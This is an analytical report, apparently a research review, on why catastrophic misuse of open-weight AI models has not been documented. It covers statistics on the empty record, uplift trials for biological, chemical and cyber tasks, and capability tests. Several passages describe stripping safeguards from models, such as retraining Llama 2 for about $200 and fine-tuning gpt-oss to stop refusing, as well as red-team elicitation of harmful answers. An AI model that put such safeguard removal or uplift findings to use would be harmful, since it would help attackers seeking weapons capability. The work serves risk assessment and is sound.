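The null record is more useful for comparing claims about the hazard than for estimating it from scratch. Take annual hazards of 0.3 and 1.5 percent, which are close to the chances that experts in a forecasting survey gave for a deadly human-caused epidemic without and with a large advance in AI. The difference matters for policy, since the higher hazard is five times the lower one. But the chance of 3.4 years without an attack is 99 percent at the lower hazard and 95 percent at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is

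$$e^{-(0.015 - 0.003) \times 3.4} = e^{-0.041} \approx 0.96$$

Someone who began with even odds should now put them at about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower hazard. The record would have to stay empty for about 190 years ($\ln 10 / 0.012$) to favour the lower hazard by ten to one.

If open-weight models caused one catastrophic attack a year on average, there would be only a 3 percent chance of an empty record since Llama 2. An empty record is about 30 times as likely under a hazard of 0.3 percent. Anyone who predicted yearly attacks from July 2023 was almost certainly wrong, unless attacks have gone unrecognised. The record is still too short to be a real test of warnings of a 1.5 percent chance each year. Analysts can check forecasts of nuclear terrorism in the same way, using decades of record instead of a few years.

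How strongly an empty record counts against an average of one attack a year depends on how long suitable models have existed. If they have existed for only six months, that rate would still produce no recorded attacks 61 percent of the time. But anyone who defends the claim this way has to accept that earlier models were not good enough to enable an attack.

A single documented attack would be much stronger evidence about whether the hazard is 0.3 or 1.5 percent than the years without an attack have been. An attack is five times as likely at the higher hazard, so the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.96 to 4.8, and even prior odds would become 83 to 17 in favor of the higher hazard. It would take about 130 more years without an attack to bring the odds back to even.

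*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in safety tests, where researchers try to get harmful answers out of a model. It compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate, using a test of 520 prompts. A test with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, while a test with one has a ratio of 1.54, which is stronger evidence because it is further from the neutral value of 1. A clean test becomes weaker evidence as the harm gets rarer. At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result is the stronger evidence, because some harmful answers should have turned up. For the same reason, the null record counts heavily against a claim of yearly attacks.

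### Unseen attacks and growing hazards

The calculations so far assume that the public would learn of every attack and of the model's part in it. If the public learns of both with probability $d$ in each case, documented cases occur at a rate of $hd$. The chance of an empty record rises to $e^{-hdT}$, and the upper bound on the attack rate becomes $3/(dT)$. With 3.4 years of exposure, the bound is 1.8 attacks a year if $d$ is 50 percent and 8.8 if $d$ is 10 percent.

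The article *Missing data as data* illustrates the point with burglaries. If 99 percent of a city's residents respond to a survey and report no burglaries, there were probably few or none. Zero reports are much less informative if only 10 percent of residents have responded. When an incident involves an open-weight model, the model's role is the part most likely to go unreported.

Slow detection also weakens the evidence. If a model's role always takes a year to become public, no attack from the last 12 months can have been documented yet. That leaves 2.4 years of effective exposure since Llama 2, and the bound rises from 0.88 to 1.25 attacks a year.

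A constant hazard is the least realistic assumption, because developers keep releasing better models. If the hazard changes over time, the chance of an empty record depends on its total over the whole period:

$$P(\text{no event}) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

If the hazard has doubled every year since Llama 2, most of the expected attacks fall in recent months, and the upper bound on today's hazard is 2.3 attacks a year instead of 0.88. If it has grown tenfold every year, the bound is 6.9. The absence of attacks in the early years does little to lower these bounds, because it is mostly evidence about weaker models.

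*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". The paper considers it especially serious for advanced AI, where there may be harms nobody has thought of yet. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for the government when they estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

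### Rare attacks that do most of the damage

Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model, in which total losses depend on how many events occur and how much each one costs:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of events up to time $t$, and $Z_i$ is the loss from event $i$. An empty record puts a limit on the number of events but contains no information about the losses, since there are none to measure.

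The size of losses matters a great deal for terrorism because a few attacks kill far more people than the rest. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analyzes 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among those with at least 10 deaths, the death tolls fit a power law with an exponent of about 2.4, which means that attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are about 25 times rarer. If the pattern held at every size, attacks with 1,000 or more deaths would make up about 1 in 630 of the attacks with at least 10 deaths, but about 16 percent of the expected deaths. Most short records would contain no attack that large and would therefore understate the average harm.

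Clauset and Woodard used the smaller attacks to estimate the chance of one at least as deadly as those of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. They put the chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2007 at 11 to 35 percent. They reached a similar result using only data up to 1998. Those thirty years included no attack on that scale, but the smaller attacks were enough to infer that one was fairly likely.

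Tech Against Terrorism's 30-plus cases are poorly suited to Clauset and Woodard's method because they cover AI assistance of any kind, from open or closed models. The method also treats attacks worldwide as products of one stable process, but the worry is that AI will change that process. White (2013), in a *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, had doubts even about the method's original use, because it predicts rare events from large-scale historical trends alone.

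### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes could be missing from the record because nobody would have survived to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. Suppose a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption has a probability $P$ of happening in some period, and humanity has a probability $Q$ of surviving it. Survivors looking back would find such a catastrophe with a probability of $PQ/(1-P+PQ)$, which is lower than $P$. The true probability exceeds what survivors see by a factor of

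$$\eta = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

If $P$ is 50 percent and $Q$ is 10 percent, survivors find a past catastrophe only 1 time in 11, and $\eta$ is 5.5. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, $\eta$ is infinite, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history is then no guide. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly warned that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security".

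Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. People know both how many eruptions there have been and that humanity has survived, and survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this cancels the supposed bias. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike someone on Earth, the Martian could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life there. But if both know the same facts about the Earth's past, they should reach the same estimate of the risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online forum post, also argues that observers learn nothing about the risk from their own survival that they could not already learn from the historical record.

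Thomas has the stronger argument, but the dispute hardly matters for the null record. An attack that injures 51 people, or even one that kills a million, leaves billions of people to notice it. When $Q$ is 1, $\eta$ is also 1, and everyone in the dispute would agree that there is no bias. Even if an attack had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity and $P$ were 50 percent, the correction would be about half a percent.

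### Luck and near misses

Chance alone could explain the absence of attacks, even if the underlying risk were well above zero. If the hazard since Llama 2's release had been 0.3 attacks a year, we would expect about one attack by now, but there would still be a 36 percent chance of seeing none. At 0.2 a year, that chance would be 51 percent.

The claim that the world has been lucky implies that the expected number of attacks was well above zero. The absence of recorded attacks is some evidence against this, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. A lucky run also does not make an attack overdue. If the hazard is constant, the chance of an attack next year is the same after three quiet years as after one.

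Near misses can provide some of the missing support because they are more common than catastrophes. Suppose investigators had found three serious plots since Llama 2 in which an open-weight model supplied a step that the plotters could not manage alone, and that 5 percent of such plots succeed. The estimated hazard would be $3/3.4 \times 0.05$, or about 4 percent a year. The estimate would be shaky, but it would rest on three events instead of none. Its weakest part is the 5 percent, which someone has to judge, and a foiled plot can be evidence that the danger is real or that the police are good at stopping it.

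No publicly documented case is a clear near miss of this kind for an open-weight model, since the Yemeni rocket cell used Claude, which is not open-weight. In principle, a lack of near misses is stronger evidence of safety than a lack of catastrophes. If investigators spotted every such plot, the rule of three would limit plots to 0.88 a year and, with the same 5 percent success rate, catastrophes to 4.4 percent a year. But investigators would miss many plots, since one that fails early may leave nothing to find. If they spotted only one in ten, the limit on catastrophes would rise to 44 percent a year.

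### The factors behind the zero

The simple product $A \times T \times s \times d$ used earlier to explain the null record can now take account of changes over time. It also helps to split $s$, the chance that a model turns a failed attempt into a catastrophe, into the share of attempts that succeed and the share of those successes that open weights enabled:

$$\text{expected observed events} = \sum_{\text{exposure}} \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{share enabled by open weights} \times \text{detection probability}$$

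If $N$ is the expected number of documented catastrophes, summed over each period in which a capable open-weight model was available, the chance of an empty record is $e^{-N}$. By the rule of three, an empty record rules out values of $N$ above about 3 with 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't show which factor keeps $N$ low.

Suppose one world has 40 attempts a year, of which 1 percent succeed, and another has 2 attempts a year, of which 20 percent succeed. In both, open weights enabled half of the successes, and the public learns of 80 percent of those cases. The expected number of documented attacks is then 0.16 a year in both worlds, and each has a 58 percent chance of an empty record after 3.4 years. But different changes would make documented attacks frequent. In the world with many clumsy attempts, a better model that raised the success rate to 20 percent would increase the expected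 number to 3.2 a year. In the world with a few competent attempts, a better model might change little, but a rise to 40 attempts a year would also increase the expected number to 3.2.

Studying the separate factors can distinguish these worlds much faster than waiting. Controlled trials and capability tests provide evidence about the success rate and how much of it is due to the model, the history of terrorism and crime about the number of attempts, and past investigations about detection. Kaur's analysis shows how informative a well-designed test can be. If a method elicits harmful output from a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time, one failure to elicit it multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. By comparison, the 3.4 years since Llama 2 have shifted the odds between annual hazards of 0.3 and 1.5 percent by about 4 percent towards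 the lower one.

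## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Researchers can test the low-uplift explanation without waiting for an attack. They give some people a model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task, and compare the results. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. The tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous work, such as writing a plan that nobody will carry out or doing harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

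### The Llama 2 hackathon and the first comparisons with the internet

The best-known early study of an open-weight model had no internet-only group. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed as bioterrorists, openly stated their aims, and tried to find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They questioned Meta's ordinary Llama 2 chat model and a version that other developers had retrained to ignore its safeguards.

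The ordinary version of the model almost always refused to help, while the retrained one nearly always tried. No participant collected all the necessary information within the one to three hours allowed, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would make more people able to acquire pandemic agents, however good their safeguards were.

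Critics objected that without an internet-only group, nobody could tell whether Llama 2 had taught the participants more than a search engine would have. This objection is hard to answer because, according to the paper, online sources and scientific publications already contained enough to map out several routes to the virus. The study did produce good evidence about safeguards, since retraining the model to drop them cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million for the original training.

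Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had AI with people who did not. In one, RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Experts scored how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value for the difference in scores as 0.64. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in 64 percent of such studies.

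OpenAI tested GPT-4, a closed model, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. This correction reduces the risk of false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

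Meta's trials of Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), are the most relevant of the early ones because they compared using an open-weight model with using the internet alone. In the chemical and biological trial, pairs of people with little or moderate skill had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. In the cyber trial, 62 of Meta's own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking exercise with the internet alone and then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift in either trial. Everyone in the cyber trial used the model second, after some practice, so the order should, if anything, have made the model look more helpful. But the paper gives no confidence interval for either result, so readers can't judge how large an effect Meta could have missed.

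### Planning trials with newer models

The results changed with the next generation of closed models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues report that participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. They list the analysis as descriptive, meaning it had no significance test.

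Even the better plans had serious faults. Anthropic found that both models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic nevertheless applied stricter safeguards when it released Opus 4, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action" (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

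Anthropic later ran a trial of its 2026 model, Mythos Preview, with biologists who had doctorates. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's safety tests, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model. The exact scores differ between published summaries, but in all of them the model helped. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6.

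The largest planning trial had more mixed results. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested an unreleased closed model with 527 participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a relevant degree. Participants planned either a chemical, biological or radiological attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, or the smuggling of nuclear material. One group used only public tools, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones were made using the model.

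Amazon's test for "material uplift" required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its content filters, and a repeat test found no results above the thresholds. A model that helped people greatly with new plans but only slightly with revised ones would not meet the standard, so a model can provide a fair amount of help without showing "material uplift".

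The newest trial, in November 2026, is the only one that used current open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, earned about 85 percent of that group's points.

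Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no group working with the internet alone, which was also the main fault of the 2023 hackathon. If ten people with a search engine had all scored zero, the Kimi result would look like rare but real uplift. The trial is also too small to show how rare such high scorers are, since one in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. It does offer some reassurance, because it suggests that most novices make no real progress in five hours with either model.

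### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 used models from about the same period and got nearly opposite results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. The novices got about 5 percent right with the internet alone and over 17 percent right with a choice of models, nearly all of them closed. The paper summarises this as "4.16× more accurate" (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio: the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models.

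The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. There was no uplift on one set of problems, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding the right information.

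Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some biology questions. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

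Only 4 of the 77 participants with the models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Still, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact genetic sequences and reagents.

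The result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to forecast it, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped run the trial. Several of them lowered their estimates of the current risk.

A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared an AI model with the internet. The participants were staff who had never worked in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues report five people in each group and a trend in favour of AI that the pilot was too small to confirm.

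### The trials compared

| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | 17, mixed skill | Seek information on obtaining a virus | Same model with safeguards | Llama 2, open-weight | Nobody got everything needed; no measure of uplift |
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | Internet | Two unnamed models | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
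| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Answer questions on biological threats | Internet | GPT-4, closed | Small gains, not significant after correction |
| Meta, July 2024 | Pairs with low or moderate skill | Plan a chemical or biological attack | Internet | Llama 3, open-weight | No significant uplift; no interval |
| Meta, July 2024 | 62 staff | Hacking exercises | Internet | Llama 3, open-weight | No significant uplift; no interval |
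| Anthropic, May 2025 | 8–10 per group | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Internet | Claude Opus 4, closed | Scores 2.53 times as high; no significance test |
| Los Alamos, December 2025 | 10 novices | Routine laboratory work | Internet | An AI reasoning model | Trend in favour of AI; too small to confirm |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Internet | Several, mostly closed | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
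| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet | Several, closed | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 with limited training | Plan an attack or smuggling | Internet | Unreleased Amazon model, closed | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| Reflection AI, November 2026 | 20 novices | Plan laboratory work on a virus | Another open-weight model | Beam and Kimi K3, open-weight | 17 of 20 scored zero; no measure of uplift |

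### How little a null result can rule out

The laboratory trial is too imprecise to show that AI does not help novices build viruses, although people often quote it as showing this. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting success by three quarters or raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

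The trial was so imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. They calculate that at the success rate they found, the trial's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) was only 36 percent for a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent for a tripling.

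Power determines how much a null result should change anyone's mind. If the models do nothing, a trial like this one has about a 95 percent chance of finding no significant difference. If they double the odds of success, it still has a 64 percent chance of finding none. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.64} \approx 1.5$$

Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now favour no effect by about 60 to 40. If the alternative is a tripling of the odds, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, which gives about 78 to 22. So the trial is fair evidence against large uplift but poor evidence against moderate uplift. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

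Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of their tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that the models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but it is probably the best single estimate of laboratory uplift from mid-2025 models.

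Smaller trials can miss even large effects. Suppose that in a trial with five people per group, four succeed with AI and one succeeds without it. The usual test gives a p-value of 0.10, which researchers would report as "no significant difference".

### Why the results clash

The trials disagree mostly because they set different tasks. A model can supply most of a written answer by itself, but it cannot hold a pipette or notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the February studies and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital work than for laboratory work. Scores for written plans also depend on graders, who have to guess whether a plan would work. Amazon's experts often disagreed. Those with technical knowledge put the biological plans' average chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6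 percent, and those with military or police experience put it at about 20 percent.

The participants' skill also matters. A novice may not know what to ask, or may follow a wrong answer for days. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and catch more mistakes. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more than students, although neither gain was significant. None of the laboratory trials in the table tested trained biologists, who are probably closer to being able to cause a catastrophe.

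Refusals account for some of the early null results. RAND's teams used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests. OpenAI gave its experts a research version that would answer, and Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards. The trials without refusals are a better guide to the risk from open-weight models, because an attacker can remove those models' safeguards. By 2025, even the safeguards on closed models may not have been much of an obstacle. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants who had access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

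The trials' results may also differ because of the age of the models. The trials from 2024 tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and models from the summer of 2023, and found little effect. Anthropic's planning trial a year later found a large one. But age doesn't explain everything, because Hong and colleagues also used Opus 4 and found no increase in completed work.

Most trials are short, and it is harder to say which way that biases their results. A real attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, whereas Reflection AI's participants had an afternoon, but people without a model would also improve with more time. Finishing a task six days sooner matters a lot in an eight-week trial but perhaps very little to someone with a year to spare.

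### How much of the null record low uplift explains

For biological attacks by novices up to the end of 2024, low uplift is a good explanation. The open-weight models of that period were weaker than the closed ones in the laboratory trial, and those closed models probably made success at a typical task less than 2.6 times as likely. Multiplying a tiny chance by 2.6 leaves a tiny chance. Suppose a novice working alone would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, and a model raised it to 2.6 in 1,000. With 4 attempts a year over the 18 months after Llama 2's release, and an 80 percent chance that the public would learn of the model's role, the expected number of documented cases is

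$$4 \times 1.5 \times 0.0016 \times 0.8 \approx 0.008$$

An empty record would then be more than 99 percent likely. The numbers of attempts and the starting chance are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

But small gains can compound. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to complete every stage alone. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five stages, overall success would be almost six times as likely. In the example above, that would still mean only about 0.02 expected cases. Compounding matters more for people with training, who start with a much better chance than 1 in 1,000.

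The case is weaker for the open-weight models of late 2026. They now outscore human experts on several biology tests, and the only published trial of them in the table is Reflection AI's, which cannot measure uplift. Anyone who says that Kimi K3 gives little uplift is therefore extrapolating from older models or from the general difficulty of laboratory work. The difficulty of laboratory work is the sounder basis, because a better chatbot does not improve its user's manual skill, although it does make fewer of the mistakes about sequences and reagents that held back participants in 2025.

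Better evidence will probably arrive too late to inform the release of any particular model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the developers released four new frontier models during it. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if they find a problem, but accepts that this works only for releases that a developer can reverse. Even a clear finding of uplift would not imply an equal increase in attacks. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

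Low uplift is a weaker explanation for the absence of catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks than in other areas. Meta's trial is more than two years old and tested people working with a chatbot, whereas hackers in recent incidents have had AI agents carry out most of an intrusion. Newer human studies are scarce. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed only one researcher with no hacking experience who used an AI tool on practice challenges, and one person is too few to measure uplift. Hackers also aren't slowed down by laboratory work, as attackers using biology would be. Zhang and colleagues often found that models did better on biology tasks alone than when a novice used them. If the same is true of hacking, a trial that measures how much a model helps a person may understate what an attacker can do by letting the model work alone.

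## Capability tests of open-weight models before and after 2025

The absence of documented catastrophic misuse since July 2023 is evidence about dangerous open-weight models only if such models existed during that period. Capability tests help show when they appeared. Testers give a model questions or tasks related to weapons or hacking, then compare its results with those of experts or other models. These tests are far quicker than trials with human participants, so there are many more of them. But they mostly measure what a model can do by itself, and a high score doesn't show that an attacker would make progress with its help.

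### What counts as a dangerous level

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model's capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of biology, where a High model gives novices meaningful help that they could not otherwise get and that allows them to create known biological threats. OpenAI judged o3, a closed model from April 2025, to be below this level. In July 2025 it treated another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

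A novice with a known pathogen is only one possible attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 AI companies' safety policies. For weapons of mass destruction, Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert", while Microsoft also considers people with doctorates in related fields. For cyberattacks, the startup Magic describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing, and then has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

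Exposure can start years earlier or later depending on which attacker is assumed. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes every attacker as having part of a ladder already built, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A virologist who lacks one rung might need only a mediocre model, while a novice who lacks most of them needs a very good one.

Zhang found that the big open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about the attackers they worry about. Reflection AI does publish risk ratings. It rated its Beam model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, which means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. This rating describes only the risk that Beam adds, so it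 can't be used to determine when exposure began.

### Open-weight models before 2025

Developers who tested open-weight models for harm in this period mostly measured how often the models refused. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples and say this approach is flawed because an attacker can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. The Llama 3 example is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran the two human trials of the model that found no significant uplift. For Llama 2, the best-known evidence is the 2023 hackathon, which had no internet-only group. Alibaba and DeepSeek released the Qwen models and DeepSeek V3 with scores for coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but published no tests of how much the models could help with weapons.

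The best argument that none of these models was dangerous relies on more careful tests of stronger models. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. The open models of 2024 were therefore roughly comparable to GPT-4, which had given biologists and students only small, statistically insignificant gains in OpenAI's trial. OpenAI later placed o3, which was much more capable than any open model of 2024, below its High capability threshold. If o3 could not help novices enough to reach that threshold, Llama 3.1 405B almost certainly couldn't either.

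Others can reasonably reply that the testing was too limited to tell. Few testers gave the early open models the web access, specialised training or other tools that a determined attacker might add. These additions matter, since Wallace and colleagues found that most of the biology gains in their study came from web browsing and the removal of refusals. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

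The argument from stronger models is more convincing when applied to novices and to AI systems that hack without supervision. For the reply to hold in those cases, web access and extra training would have had to make a 2024 model much more capable than o3, and they did not do that even for a better open model in 2025. The reply is stronger for trained attackers, because nobody published a good test of whether Llama 3.1 could help a skilled chemist or virologist avoid a serious mistake, and the High threshold was never meant to measure that.

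### DeepSeek R1 and the models of 2025

Independent testing improved greatly in 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the same tests on several open and closed models. Two of the tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench, measure hacking ability. Cybench consists of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench requires the model to exploit real flaws in web applications. A third test, GPQA, has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

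| Released | Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7 | 26.7 | 72.6 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 | 81.3 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 | 71.2 |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 | 79.3 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 | 83.8 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
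| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 | 86.9 |

R1 scored low on the hacking puzzles, and V3, its 2024 predecessor, was probably no better, because DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 extra training in reasoning. Only seven months after R1, gpt-oss solved about three times as many of the Cybench puzzles as R1 had and slightly outscored Opus 4. The open models were closer to the closed ones in science than in hacking, and by November Kimi K2 Thinking was ahead of Opus 4 on GPQA.

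A real intrusion takes much longer than a puzzle because an attacker has to complete many steps in the right order. This difference affected the results of an evaluation that had models try to break into practice targets such as a shop and a bank. In *deepseek v4 thinks different*, a blog post from April 2026, a security researcher reported that DeepSeek V3.2, from the end of 2025, had made no material progress on this evaluation, but that the V4 generation was a strong improvement.

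The best open model is also not always the most downloaded. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10 percent as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. So although a model's capabilities become available at release, their use may spread slowly.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss. OpenAI published the study on August 5, 2025, the day it released the model. Besides testing the version it planned to release, the company retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and then to be as good as possible at either biology or hacking. The imagined attacker had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and had a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

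The biology version, which could search the web, beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It wrote good long answers to questions about biological threats, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

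The hacking version barely improved. Neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and stopping too early, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while examining software in private, but doing so on a live network would risk alerting its defenders.

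OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models. With retraining and web access, gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, and it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Without retraining or web access, another open model was at or near its level on most tests. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise reports that no open model consistently led in biology. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

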